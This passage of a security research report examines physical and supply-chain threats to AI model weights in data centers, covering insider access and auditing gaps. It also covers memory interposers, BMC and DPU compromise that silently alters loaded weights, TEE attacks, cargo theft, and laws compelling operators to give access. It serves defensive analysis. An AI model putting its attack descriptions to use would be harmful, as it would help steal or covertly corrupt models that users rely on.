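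This is a strong defense against someone who opens a running server. It is weaker against an interposer, because the attacker fits the device while the server is off and collects the data after it returns to service. During an approved repair, the operator expects the chassis to be open. Google and Microsoft also check hardware components as a machine starts, but a passive interposer runs no firmware, so those checks would probably miss it. An operator would need to inspect the machine before putting it back into use.

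Separating physical from administrative access matters most against the 2025 attacks, which need both. Microsoft's engineers have no standing administrator rights and must request temporary ones, which the company logs. AWS requires several people to approve sensitive operations, and different teams run the systems that grant access and those that monitor it. A technician's accomplice would have to get past these controls.

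AWS goes further and says that its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data on its main computing service, which runs on a system called Nitro. That claim concerns administrators, and the Ritual engineer argues in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that Nitro doesn't help against an Amazon insider with physical access to the machine.

### Hyperscalers, GPU clouds and colocation sites

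The table compares what the companies themselves say they do.

| Barrier | Hyperscalers | CoreWeave | Colocation sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Two-factor checks with biometrics (Microsoft, AWS) | Biometrics for employees, photo ID for visitors | Two-factor checks for the data center and suites (Digital Realty) |
| Escorts | For all visitors (Microsoft, AWS) | For all guests and vendors | "As needed" (Digital Realty) |
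| Cameras | Every rack (Microsoft), server-room doors (AWS) | Every cage, aisle and door | Building perimeter and inside the data center (Digital Realty) |
| Rack | Alarmed enclosures in some cases (Google) | Locked cabinets | Largely the customer's choice |
| Administrator access | Temporary and logged (Microsoft) | "As needed for critical operations" | The customer administers its own servers |

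Colocation looks weakest at the rack, because the operator secures the building but leaves the customer to decide how to protect the machines. Its one advantage is that the people who repair the servers work for a different company from the people who administer them, whereas a hyperscaler has to separate those roles among its own employees. CoreWeave describes its physical barriers in about as much detail as the hyperscalers do, but says less about how it limits what its administrators can do.

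A company's description also may not match the building where a particular model runs. CoreWeave's *Security* says the company requires its colocation providers to follow SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common security frameworks. Even Google keeps some servers in other companies' data centers. A developer that wants to know who can open its servers needs the rules for the specific site.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits check

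For a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor tests a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over a period, often a year. The criterion most relevant to hardware tampering, CC6.4, requires the company to allow only authorized people physical access to its facilities and protected assets.

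For the Digital Realty report, the auditor watched how the doors, badges and visitor logs worked at each site, and looked at a sample of access requests to see whether the right person had approved them. It confirmed that the company reviewed its employees' and contractors' access to customer suites at least once a year, and that it removed departing workers' access within one business day. It also checked that cameras were in place and that the system kept footage for 90 days. The auditor found no exceptions in any of these tests.

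None of those tests involved opening a server. The report covers only space, physical security, cooling, fire protection and power, so it excludes remote hands and customers' own machines. A remote-hands technician with a valid badge and an approved request could install an interposer without causing any test to fail. Digital Realty's auditor also promises only "reasonable, but not absolute" assurance.

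An audit of a cloud company can also leave out the controls at the firm that hosts its servers. OVHcloud, for example, uses an outside firm for data center hosting, and its public audit summary for 2025 says that this firm needs effective controls of its own. A developer renting from such a company would also have to read the hosting firm's audit.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company has to assess its risks, choose controls for them and show that it follows its own procedures. The controls can include secure areas and equipment maintenance, but certification doesn't mean anybody has inspected a particular machine. Verda, a GPU cloud company, says its certifications verify how it runs its platform and "do not change what the platform can access".

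Amazon's audits are broader. AWS says outside auditors check it against more than 2,600 requirements a year and may interview staff, watch camera feeds and observe hallways. They also examine equipment, but the example AWS gives is electronic access-control devices, not servers.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that the most widely used standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, were not designed for sites that train frontier models. It lists physical security against skilled state attackers among the gaps. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called for a standard specific to AI data centers because none existed. To find an interposer, an auditor would have to take a server out of service, open it and compare its memory slots with those of a machine known to be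 clean, which neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires.

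## How often do data-center insiders abuse their access?

The rate of insider abuse is unknown because American companies rarely have to report it. The court cases below are mostly thefts of equipment for resale, and one allegedly went on for about three years. They show that people with routine access remove and swap computer parts, but not how often anyone does it to steal data.

*Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, says the public knows little about physical intrusions at data centers because reporting them is not mandatory. It cites industry surveys in which breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders, but this ratio doesn't show how often either occurs. The report also notes that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers, although commercial clouds that host federal AI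 systems must meet federal physical security requirements.

### Thefts that reached court

The case closest to a third-party data center comes from Secaucus, New Jersey. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Ivan Sierra and Donald Wilson* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020), Wilson was a data center engineer at a Chicago company that kept much of its equipment at a site there. His job included removing old machines and giving them to a contractor to destroy. Sierra worked for networking companies and had regular access to the site. Prosecutors allege that the two stole servers and drives from Secaucus and later from the company's Chicago offices, where Wilson photographed equipment so that Sierra could choose what to take. Sierra allegedly sold the equipment for more than $500,000 and paid Wilson about $50,000.

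*Two Men Charged in Conspiracy to Steal Computer Equipment From Chicago Company* (2020), a U.S. Department of Justice press release, dates the scheme from 2015 to 2018. The indictment doesn't include how the scheme was discovered. Wilson worked for the customer and Sierra for network suppliers, so the operator's vetting of its own staff might not have covered either man. The company kept sensitive customer data on its equipment, but prosecutors charged the pair with moving stolen goods, not with taking the data.

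A 2026 case from Maine is closer in method to an interposer attack because it involved opening computers and replacing parts. *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the FBI arrested Terry Liu, a supervisor at U.S. Customs and Border Protection. Before the arrest, Liu allegedly took processors, memory modules and drives from at least 46 government computers, replaced them with inferior ones and traded the originals for store credit. Liu's computer duties were limited to support, and the port director had forbidden Liu in writing to move computers or parts. Hidden cameras recorded Liu opening machines on the midnight shift. *US border agent charged with stealing computer parts at Maine office* (Weidmayer, 2026) places all 46 computers at the Calais border crossing, while the Tom's Hardware article places them across three sites. These were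 office computers, without a data center's barriers around them.

Insiders can also steal retired equipment. A driver for Wisetek, a company that disposes of old computers, pleaded guilty to stealing devices during disposal jobs, as Staub (2025) reported in *ITAD employee admits to stealing and reselling devices*. The charges also describe fake certificates for the clients. Staub's later article, *Former Wisetek driver sentenced for ITAD theft* (2025), reported that the scheme involved thousands of devices that had undergone little or no data destruction, and that many were still missing. Encrypting the files would greatly reduce an AI developer's loss from a stolen drive.

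TweakTown's *Amazon manager stole $273,000 worth of PC gear, faces 20 years prison* and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CBP IT employee pleads guilty* report two more guilty pleas, both in cases involving storage sites. The table compares the five cases.

| Person | Access | Duration or extent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center engineer and network worker | Removal of old machines, regular entry to the site | About three years | U.S. Department of Justice |
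| Border supervisor | IT support duties, night shifts | At least 46 computers | Tom's Hardware |
| Disposal driver | Collection of clients' old equipment | Thefts during 2023 | Staub |
| Amazon operations manager | Management access to a warehouse | June 2020 to September 2021 | TweakTown |
| Government IT employee | Worked where the agency stored laptops | 27 laptops in one day, first sale three months later | U.S. Department of Justice |

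People who steal goods have to sell them, and a sale can expose the theft. Townhall reports that a person accused of stealing phones from the House of Representatives told a pawn shop to sell them only in parts, which would get around the House's tracking software. Someone bought an intact phone on eBay and called the help desk number on its screen. A thief who copies an attestation key leaves nothing missing from the inventory and doesn't need to sell anything on a public marketplace.

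Theft through a login is a separate problem from physical tampering. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice accused a Google engineer named Ding of stealing trade secrets about the data centers where Google trains and hosts large AI models. The alleged theft involved files, so better locks and cameras around the servers would not have prevented it.

### Recruitment by states

An intelligence service can recruit someone who already has access, or place its own candidate. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND center behind the 2024 study of model weights, described the methods in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Recruiters may offer money, or tell a story that fits what the person already believes. An employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive might be told that a journalist needs the material. Recruiters can also start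 by asking for small favors that break a rule, then threaten to report the violations. Some countries threaten relatives. A well-resourced service could train candidates and send them to apply for jobs, but Nevo could not say how common this is.

Nevo was talking mainly about people who work at AI companies. Money and threats would presumably work on a repair technician too, and the technician may have less reason to care about the developer. Most of the successful spies Nevo cites passed on information and did not touch hardware. One was Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001.

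According to Dark Reading's *Chinese Intel Agents Indicted for 5-Year IP Theft Campaign*, Chinese intelligence officers recruited two employees at a French aerospace manufacturer's office in Suzhou. One of them, Tian Xi, installed malware on company machines, which would not have required opening a computer. The other, Gu Gen, warned the conspirators about what law enforcement had detected, even though he was the IT and security manager, whom a company would normally rely on to catch an insider like Tian.

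The clearest example of physical access comes from a nuclear site. In 2007 a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, helped get Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware, into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, according to the newspaper De Volkskrant. The newspaper spoke to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch intelligence services. One source said the malware was on a water pump that van Sabben installed, according to SecurityWeek. The details remain uncertain, because the same newspaper's 2019 account had an Iranian engineer spreading the malware, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024).

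If the later account is right, van Sabben's role went unreported for about 17 years. It is unclear whether he knew exactly what he was doing. A data center technician could also install a tampered spare part without knowing it, and a background check would not prevent that.

### What the lack of known interposer attacks shows

None of these cases involved an interposer, and the 2025 demonstrations came from university teams. Even a completely empty public record would be weak evidence that nobody has used one. Suppose that *d* is the chance that somebody discovers a given attack and makes it public. If *k* attacks have taken place and each has the same independent chance of exposure, then:

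chance that the public hears of none = (1 − d)^k

If each attack has a 50 percent chance (*d*) of becoming public, ten attacks would almost certainly produce at least one public case. If *d* is 5 percent, there is a 60 percent chance that all ten stay secret, and the chance that every attack stays secret would fall below 5 percent only after about 60 attacks. A lack of public cases would therefore be evidence against widespread tampering, but not against a few carefully chosen operations.

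There are good reasons to think *d* is low. A thief can remove the interposer after taking a key, the server keeps working, and some operators promise to keep camera footage for only 90 days. A company that finds an interposer may have no duty to announce it, and a government that placed one would try to keep it secret.

The cheap versions have also been public only since autumn 2025, though a state might have had its own much earlier. Nevo gives a precedent from cryptography. Researchers published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking method, in the late 1980s. IBM later revealed that it had found the method in the mid-1970s and that the National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it.

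A lack of attacks could also mean that thieves have had little need for them. Most AI services run without confidential computing, according to Jain and colleagues, so thieves seldom need an interposer. If more developers turn on this protection, thieves will have more reason to attack it, and the past record will be a poorer guide to future risk.

### An estimate for 50, 500 and 5,000 people

Suppose that *N* people have access, and that each has a yearly chance *p* of turning dishonest and succeeding without anybody noticing. If they act independently, the chance of at least one success in a year is:

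1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody knows *p*, so the two values in the table are only illustrations. The thefts above can't be used to estimate *p*, because there is no count of the honest people who had the same access or of the thieves who were never caught. Stealing a drive to sell is also much easier than extracting a key.

| People with access | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
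| 500 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.3% |

In this model, cutting the number of people from 500 to 50 reduces the risk about as much as making each person ten times less likely to succeed. The risk also grows over time. With 50 people and *p* at 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success over five years is about 22 percent.

Nevo used the same arithmetic for employees who can read a model's weights directly. If a chief executive were 98 percent sure that each of 50 such employees would not leak the weights, there would still be almost a two-thirds chance that at least one would. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 people. But without evidence, 2 percent is far too high an estimate of the chance that a technician would install an interposer, because the technician would have to carry out a difficult attack, while an employee with full read access already has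 the weights.

The assumption that insiders turn malicious independently of one another is doubtful. One recruiter may approach several people at the same site, or a dishonest manager may hire friends. For the same average *p*, such links tend to make it less likely that anybody turns malicious in a given year, but more likely that several people do so together. This seriously weakens any rule that relies on two people watching each other.

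### Requiring two people

Suppose now that the operator sends two people to every job and never changes the pairs. There are *N*/2 pairs, and both members have to take part. If *q* is the chance that the second person joins in once the first has turned, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − pq)^(N/2)

If the two people decide independently, *q* is the same as *p*. The table keeps *p* at 1 in 1,000 and shows what happens when partners are easier to persuade.

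| People with access | One person is enough | Two needed, independent | Partner joins 1 time in 10 | Partner joins 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.0025% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.025% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.25% | 22% | 71% |

The rule is extremely effective when partners are independent. If one partner in ten would join in, the risk is roughly 100 times higher, though still far below the risk when one person is enough. If dishonest workers can find each other and swap shifts, a theft only requires at least two of them among the 5,000, and the chance of that is about 96 percent. Assigning pairs randomly at short notice would make it harder for them to work together.

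A second person can also report what the first one does. Nevo says there is a lot of evidence that someone near a spy usually suspects them, so catching the spy often depends on whether that person speaks up.

A technician usually needs an accomplice with administrator rights to carry out the 2025 attacks, which works somewhat like a two-person rule. But if the operator or a government directs both workers, *q* is close to 1 and the rule gives almost no protection. Using people from different companies should lower *q*, since they have different managers and may barely know each other. They could still collude, as Wilson and Sierra did while working for different companies.

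## Could a server or spare part be tampered with before it is installed?

Yes. The National Security Agency (NSA) has intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign buyers, fitted implants and sent it on, according to its own internal documents. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker did this to an AI server to steal a model, though American officials have reportedly hidden location trackers in some. An attacker who tampered with equipment before delivery would not have to enter a guarded building. But it can be hard to target a particular customer this way, because someone who alters a part early in its journey may not know who will receive it.

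### From the component factory to the rack

Many companies handle an AI server before it runs. Different firms make the GPUs, the memory and the circuit boards, and a contract manufacturer usually assembles them. Google designs its own servers and deals with manufacturers directly, while a smaller cloud company may buy finished machines from a brand such as Dell or Supermicro. Companies rarely publish how long each stage takes, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

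| Stage | Who has custody | Time | Usual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component factory | Chip, memory or board maker | Weeks to months | Electrical tests |
| Component storage | Distributor or freight company | Days to months | Labels and quantities |
| Assembly | Contract manufacturer or server brand | Days to weeks | Tests of the working server, list of parts |
| Freight | Trucking companies, airlines, customs | Days by air, weeks by sea | Seals, trackers, occasional customs checks |
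| Warehouse | Logistics company or operator | Days to months | Seals and serial numbers |
| Loading dock | Operator | Hours to weeks | Delivery compared with the order |
| Installation | Operator's technicians or the manufacturer's | Hours to days | Startup tests, firmware checks |

Most of these checks are meant to find defects, mistakes or missing goods, so they would probably miss a passive interposer that leaves the memory working. Seals help only if the people at the loading dock know what the original seal looked like, and an intelligence service can probably copy it.

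Some manufacturers offer a better check. Dell's Secured Component Verification records the identity of each main part at the factory and signs the list, so that the customer can compare it with the server that arrives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a guide to such checks, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, in 2022. The comparison should reveal a swapped module with a different serial number. The comparison would probably not detect an interposer, which has no serial number to report, or any part altered before the factory made the list.

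Control over who handles a server can be especially weak at a colocation site. A customer may ship servers there, in boxes labeled with the customer's name, weeks before anyone unpacks them. Any alarm built into a server is also useless while the server has no power.

### Can a tampered part reach one particular customer?

Memory modules are interchangeable, and a worker at a memory factory usually can't tell where a given one will go. Suppose that 5 percent of a factory's modules go to the target, and that a dishonest worker alters *n* of them at random. Then:

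chance that at least one reaches the target = 1 − 0.95^n

The worker would have to alter 59 modules to have a 95 percent chance of success. About 56 of those would go to other customers, any of whom might discover the tampering. Someone who intercepts a pallet addressed to the target has to alter only one module.

Spare parts also travel to a known address, but they may then sit on a shelf until they are needed. At the rates Meta reported, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a memory fault roughly every 4 to 12 days. If one of 100 spare modules is altered and technicians choose at random, they would install about 50 others first on average, which would take 200 to 600 days. A technician who knew which module was altered could install it at the next repair.

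The module must also be useful to the attacker once it is installed. BadRAM, a 2024 attack from the Battering RAM team that has since been patched, is the best example of what an altered module can do without an interposer. Each module has a small chip that stores its size, which the processor reads at startup. The researchers used about $10 of equipment to rewrite this chip so that the module appeared larger than it was, which made two memory addresses lead to the same location. The attacker still needed control of the server's system software, which a tampered module doesn't provide.

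An interposer also can't send out what it records, so someone has to come back for it. An attacker who tampers with a server before delivery might therefore prefer to target the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's main board that administrators use to restart the machine or update its firmware remotely. The BMC has its own processor and network connection, and it runs even when the server is off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centers and built nine working exploits. It warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines.

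Those vulnerabilities may also let an attacker tamper with a server without touching it. But someone who has the server for an afternoon could replace the BMC's firmware directly, and an operator that checks only the list of parts would miss the change because every part would still be present.

### Brokers and the memory shortage

Buyers who can't get memory from the manufacturer during the shortage may turn to brokers, who resell surplus or used parts. Those parts pass through more hands, and the buyer may not be able to trace who has had them. There is little public evidence that the largest operators have bought memory this way. They can sign long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make most of the world's memory chips. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would leave the consumer memory business, partly to improve supply for its larger customers.

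Smaller clouds and colocation customers are more exposed, as is anyone who buys a finished server without knowing where the manufacturer got its memory. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, writes that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. This shows that a part with a false history can get through ordinary purchasing checks, but it isn't evidence of spying, because counterfeiters normally want to sell a poor part at a good price.

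*Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that David Warrick of Overhaul, a company that tracks supply-chain risk, links the rise in AI cargo theft partly to high demand for memory chips. Stolen memory may be resold through brokers, so a buyer who uses them could receive modules that a thief had held for weeks.

### What happens to a part that fails

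A failed part goes back along much the same route and may then be sent to someone else as a replacement. The times below are also rough estimates.

| Step | Who has custody | Time | Usual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Technician | Minutes to hours | Serial number compared with the work ticket |
| Storage on site | Operator | Days to weeks | Inventory counts |
| Return | Freight company | Days | Tracking number |
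| Refurbishment | Manufacturer or its repair contractor | Weeks | Test that the part works |
| Reuse as a spare | Manufacturer's or operator's parts store | Days to months | Another working test at installation |
| Destruction | Operator or disposal company | Hours on site, weeks elsewhere | A witness or a certificate |

Drives are the obvious risk when hardware leaves the data center because they keep their data without power. AWS says it does not let storage media leave its control until it has securely decommissioned them. A certificate from an outside disposal company is weaker assurance, as the Wisetek case showed. Memory modules are much less sensitive because they normally lose their contents within seconds or minutes of losing power.

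Processors are easier to overlook. Someone at an outside repair shop could extract an attestation key from a returned server, as a technician could at the operator's own repair bench, but with no guards nearby. The operator would have to withdraw its custody endorsement before the server left the building.

Among replacement parts coming into a data center, refurbished spares are the main risk. Manufacturers' warranties often allow them to send a refurbished part instead of a new one, and the customer may never learn who had it before. A repair contractor tests whether the part works, but that test may not reveal tampering.

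Operators can avoid some of this risk by keeping their used parts. Dell sells a service that lets customers keep failed components instead of returning them. Microsoft dismantles retired servers at its "Circular Centers" and sorts the parts for reuse, and it reported reusing or recycling 90.9 percent of its servers and components in 2024. A part that moves from one Microsoft server to another is handled by fewer outsiders than one that passes through a broker, though Microsoft insiders still have access to it.

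### The NSA's interception of network equipment

The best evidence that a government can tamper with equipment in transit is an internal NSA document from June 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in his book *No Place to Hide* in May 2014. It describes "interdiction", the agency's practice of intercepting shipments of servers, routers and other network devices bound for its targets. Staff took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged them and put them back in transit. Photographs show people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, an American maker of network equipment.

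In one case the document describes, an implant contacted the NSA several months after the interception and gave the agency access to the network. The delay shows that the equipment went into service with the implant still in it. A fuller version of the document, which Der Spiegel published in 2015, named the customer as Syria's state telecommunications company.

An NSA catalog that Der Spiegel published in December 2013 describes FLUXBABBITT, a hardware implant for two Dell PowerEdge server models. The implant used a debugging connection on the processor to keep the agency's software on the machine. To install it, staff had to remove the main board from the case, which, according to the catalog, they would do after intercepting the server in transit. The entry doesn't prove that the NSA used the device, but it shows that the agency's plans included server hardware by about 2008.

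These documents are strong evidence because they are the agency's own accounts, written for its staff, but they are old and concern foreign intelligence targets, not American cloud companies. Cisco's security chief said in 2015 that the company shipped equipment for certain sensitive customers to addresses with no connection to them, so that an interceptor could not tell which box to open.

### The Supermicro dispute

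Bloomberg Businessweek made a much larger claim in October 2018, reporting that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards at factories that worked for Supermicro, an American server maker, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. According to the article, the chips connected to the BMC and could let attackers alter the server's software. Bloomberg said 17 unnamed people had confirmed the hardware tampering or other parts of the attack.

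Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusually specific terms. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in its servers, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, called for a retraction. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. In December 2018 Supermicro told customers that an outside firm had tested samples of its boards, including types it had sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware.

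Bloomberg did not retract the article, and in 2021 it published a longer one describing American investigations of Supermicro products going back about a decade. Supermicro rejected that account too. Nobody has produced one of the altered boards for independent examination, even though the original report implied that many existed.

The technique is plausible. In December 2018, the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated that a small device on the connection between a Supermicro board's BMC and its firmware chip could change the firmware as the BMC loaded it. But his demonstration doesn't show that anyone used the method. The alleged Supermicro implants remain unproven on the public record, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmed case alongside the NSA's.

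### Location trackers in AI servers

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips, to catch buyers who were diverting them to China in violation of export controls. Its sources said the shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. In a 2024 case, one source described large trackers on the boxes of a Dell shipment and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers themselves. Another had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers.

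Dell said it was not aware of any such government program, and Supermicro declined to discuss its security practices. The Reuters report relies on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than the NSA documents, but several people in the supply chain gave similar accounts. Reuters also cited a court filing in which an alleged smuggler warned others to look for trackers.

If the report is right, officials could get a device into an AI server before delivery, possibly without the manufacturer's knowledge. Using a device to read a model is much harder. A tracker has its own battery and doesn't need to connect to the server's circuits, while an implant that reads data must connect to them without causing faults. The trackers were meant for suspected smugglers, and some of those buyers found them by opening the servers.

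### The 2026 cargo thefts

NBC News reported in October 2026 that thefts of AI data center equipment in transit had caused more than $100 million in losses since June. It identified about two dozen such thefts in the United States since 2025. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes two cases from the NBC report. In one, a driver rammed an unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a hyperscale campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. The trailer turned up in a lot a few days later without its $13 million of equipment. In the other, a $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared after a similar crash, and somebody had manipulated its GPS tracker.

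Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that the thieves also use phishing and hacked accounts, and that one incident in Reno, Nevada, in 2026 caused a $38 million loss. Overhaul has tracked more than $150 million in losses over a longer period. Rogelberg reports that Overhaul found a 34 percent increase in AI-related thefts since 2024, while the value of the stolen goods more than doubled.

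Tom's Hardware lists GPS spoofing among the thieves' methods. A tracker calculates its position from satellite signals, which are weak by the time they reach the ground. A transmitter near the truck can overpower them with counterfeit signals and make the tracker report the wrong location. An operator that checks only the tracker's log could see a normal journey while the truck was parked in a warehouse. A sensor that records when a box is opened would give the operator a separate check.

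These cases show that companies can lose custody of expensive AI hardware even with an armed or police escort nearby, but they don't show that anyone has altered a server and then delivered it. A thief who wants money keeps the equipment, so the owner notices when it doesn't arrive, whereas a spy would have to return it on time, working and convincingly repackaged. The thieves do have some of the skills a spy would need, such as knowing which truck to follow and how to falsify its position.

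Stolen equipment that is later recovered is a more direct concern. In June 2026, investigators near Chicago recovered a trailer carrying $1 million of data center equipment that its owner had reported stolen in Florida. In September, thieves took two trailers from PlusAI, a self-driving truck company in California, and broke them open. One had Nvidia's name on it, but both contained only sand, which PlusAI uses as test weight. Police recovered the trailers within a day, after an acquaintance of a PlusAI executive happened to see them parked outside an office.

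If those trailers had held servers, the owner would have been tempted to put them into service. It would be safer to treat recovered machines as altered until someone has opened them, checked the boards and reinstalled the firmware. Thieves also take cargo earlier in the supply chain. In December 2024, they stole more than $7 million of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse, one day before the chips were due at a Supermicro facility. If someone had returned the chips after a few hours, they would have gone into new servers and then through the factory's normal tests.

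### Changing a model through a compromised component

An attacker who controls part of a server might want to change the model rather than copy it. Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware security products, demonstrated this kind of attack in October 2026. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), it did the work with Nvidia on an Nvidia platform. Eclypsium says other companies' hardware is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

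The attack starts from the BMC or from a data processing unit (DPU), a card with its own processor that handles networking, encryption and security work for the server. The CanSecWest talk *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit* describes DPUs as ubiquitous in AI data centers. For speed, these cards can often read and write the server's memory directly, bypassing the main processor's software. Servers can restrict which parts of memory each device may reach, and *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) notes that Eclypsium's attack requires those protections to be off.

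When an AI service starts, the server typically checks that the weights file is the approved one and then loads it. An attacker who controls the DPU can change some of the weights in memory after the check. The file on disk is still correct, so checking it again would not reveal the change. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls this an "integrity gap" between the file that was loaded and the model that is answering.

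The researchers changed a model's weights remotely so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second demonstration, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Each attack can take less than a minute and escape the user's notice, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes another possibility from the report, that a small change could make a coding model more likely to write insecure software.

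Tampering that makes a model give bad advice on only one subject is harder to detect than ordinary sabotage. Users might never notice it, because the model would work normally on everything else. Osborne describes more obvious damage in research from the University of Toronto, where flipping a single bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent, a drop users would notice almost at once.

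Nvidia responded that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Eclypsium replied that such protections depend on how the operator configures them. Both positions are consistent with the demonstration, which worked with the protections off. Two independent hardware security specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the problem, but it is unlikely to have exaggerated what its attack could do on that platform, because Nvidia took part in the work.

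The demonstrations show why a DPU or BMC would be worth tampering with. A DPU that can change memory can usually read it too, so it might copy unencrypted weights as they load. It also handles the server's network traffic, so it could send the weights out, though their size would still be an obstacle. The demonstrations don't show that anyone has shipped a compromised DPU or BMC. Eclypsium assumed the attacker already controlled the component, and an attacker could get that control through a software flaw as well as by tampering with a shipment.

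A trusted execution environment (TEE) should stop a DPU from reading or changing protected memory, because the processor blocks other devices from that memory unless the protected program allows access. But DDRop, which is newer than the 2025 attacks, combines a DDR5 interposer with control of the server to feed old encrypted data back to Intel and AMD TEEs, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

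Someone who got hold of a server before delivery could in principle fit an interposer and install hostile firmware on the BMC. If that firmware let them take over the system software, they would not need an accomplice among the administrators. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this combination. It would take far more skill than stealing a truck, and it is most plausible for an intelligence service that can choose the shipment and return it on schedule.

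## Which laws in the United States and allied countries can make an operator open its racks?

A government can order an operator to help it access a server, so it doesn't need to get in covertly. The United States, Britain, Australia, France, Germany and Norway all have laws that let officials search a data center or obtain stored files, usually with approval from a judge or a senior minister. Britain and Australia go furthest in requiring operators to do the work themselves. No published court decision in any of these countries seems to settle whether a government can make an operator attack its own trusted execution environment (TEE).

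Lawyers call this compelled assistance, meaning help that a government can legally force a company to give. The laws differ on five questions:

- Who can receive the order? A law written for telephone companies may not cover a landlord or a GPU cloud.
- Does the duty extend to physical access or to installing equipment?
- Does it reach stored model weights, or only communications?
- Must the operator keep the order secret from its customer?
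- Can the operator challenge it?

### American search warrants

To get a search warrant, American police have to show a judge probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. The Supreme Court held in Zurcher v. Stanford Daily (1978) that the owner of the place doesn't have to be a suspect. Officers can seize computers or copy what is on them, so a warrant could cover racks in any building, even if its owner has no contract with the AI developer.

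Officers rarely need to visit, because the Stored Communications Act lets them serve a warrant on a provider, whose staff then copy the data. *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2008), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, notes this power to obtain the contents of communications. The act also covers a "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions For Chapter* limits to computer storage or processing offered "to the public".

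This law fits model weights in a rented cloud fairly well, because it covers material that a customer sends to the service for storage or processing and material that the service creates by processing it. The words "to the public" leave some doubt about whether the law covers a campus that serves one customer, such as Amazon's site at New Carlisle. A company that sells the same service to everyone else would find it difficult to argue that the law doesn't apply there, and police could instead use an ordinary warrant for the building.

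A warrant can also allow officers to install monitoring tools. In United States v. Scarfo (2001), FBI agents had used a warrant to enter an office secretly and install a keystroke recorder to capture the passphrase to an encrypted file. A federal court in New Jersey upheld the search and accepted that the agents had not needed a wiretap order, because the recorder stopped while the computer's modem was in use. An interposer that captures a decryption key has a similar purpose, but the agents in Scarfo installed the recorder themselves, on a suspect's own computer.

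In an ordinary search, officers have to leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt, although a judge can let them delay this, usually for up to 30 days at first. When a provider does the copying, the government doesn't have to notify the customer, and a judge can forbid the provider from telling them if that would endanger the investigation. The provider can contest the warrant in court. Microsoft fought one for years over emails stored in Ireland, until Congress changed the law in 2018 to cover data that American providers hold abroad.

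### Individual orders under FISA

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has its own court, which works mostly in secret. To monitor a particular target, the government generally must show this court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

Individual orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can bind building owners. The U.S. Code grants legal immunity to people who assist under FISA, including a "landlord, custodian, or other person" whom the court directs to help. FISA's definition of electronic surveillance includes installing a monitoring device inside the United States, and a separate part of the act covers secret physical searches. A judge could therefore order a colocation company to let agents into a customer's cage and keep the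 entry secret.

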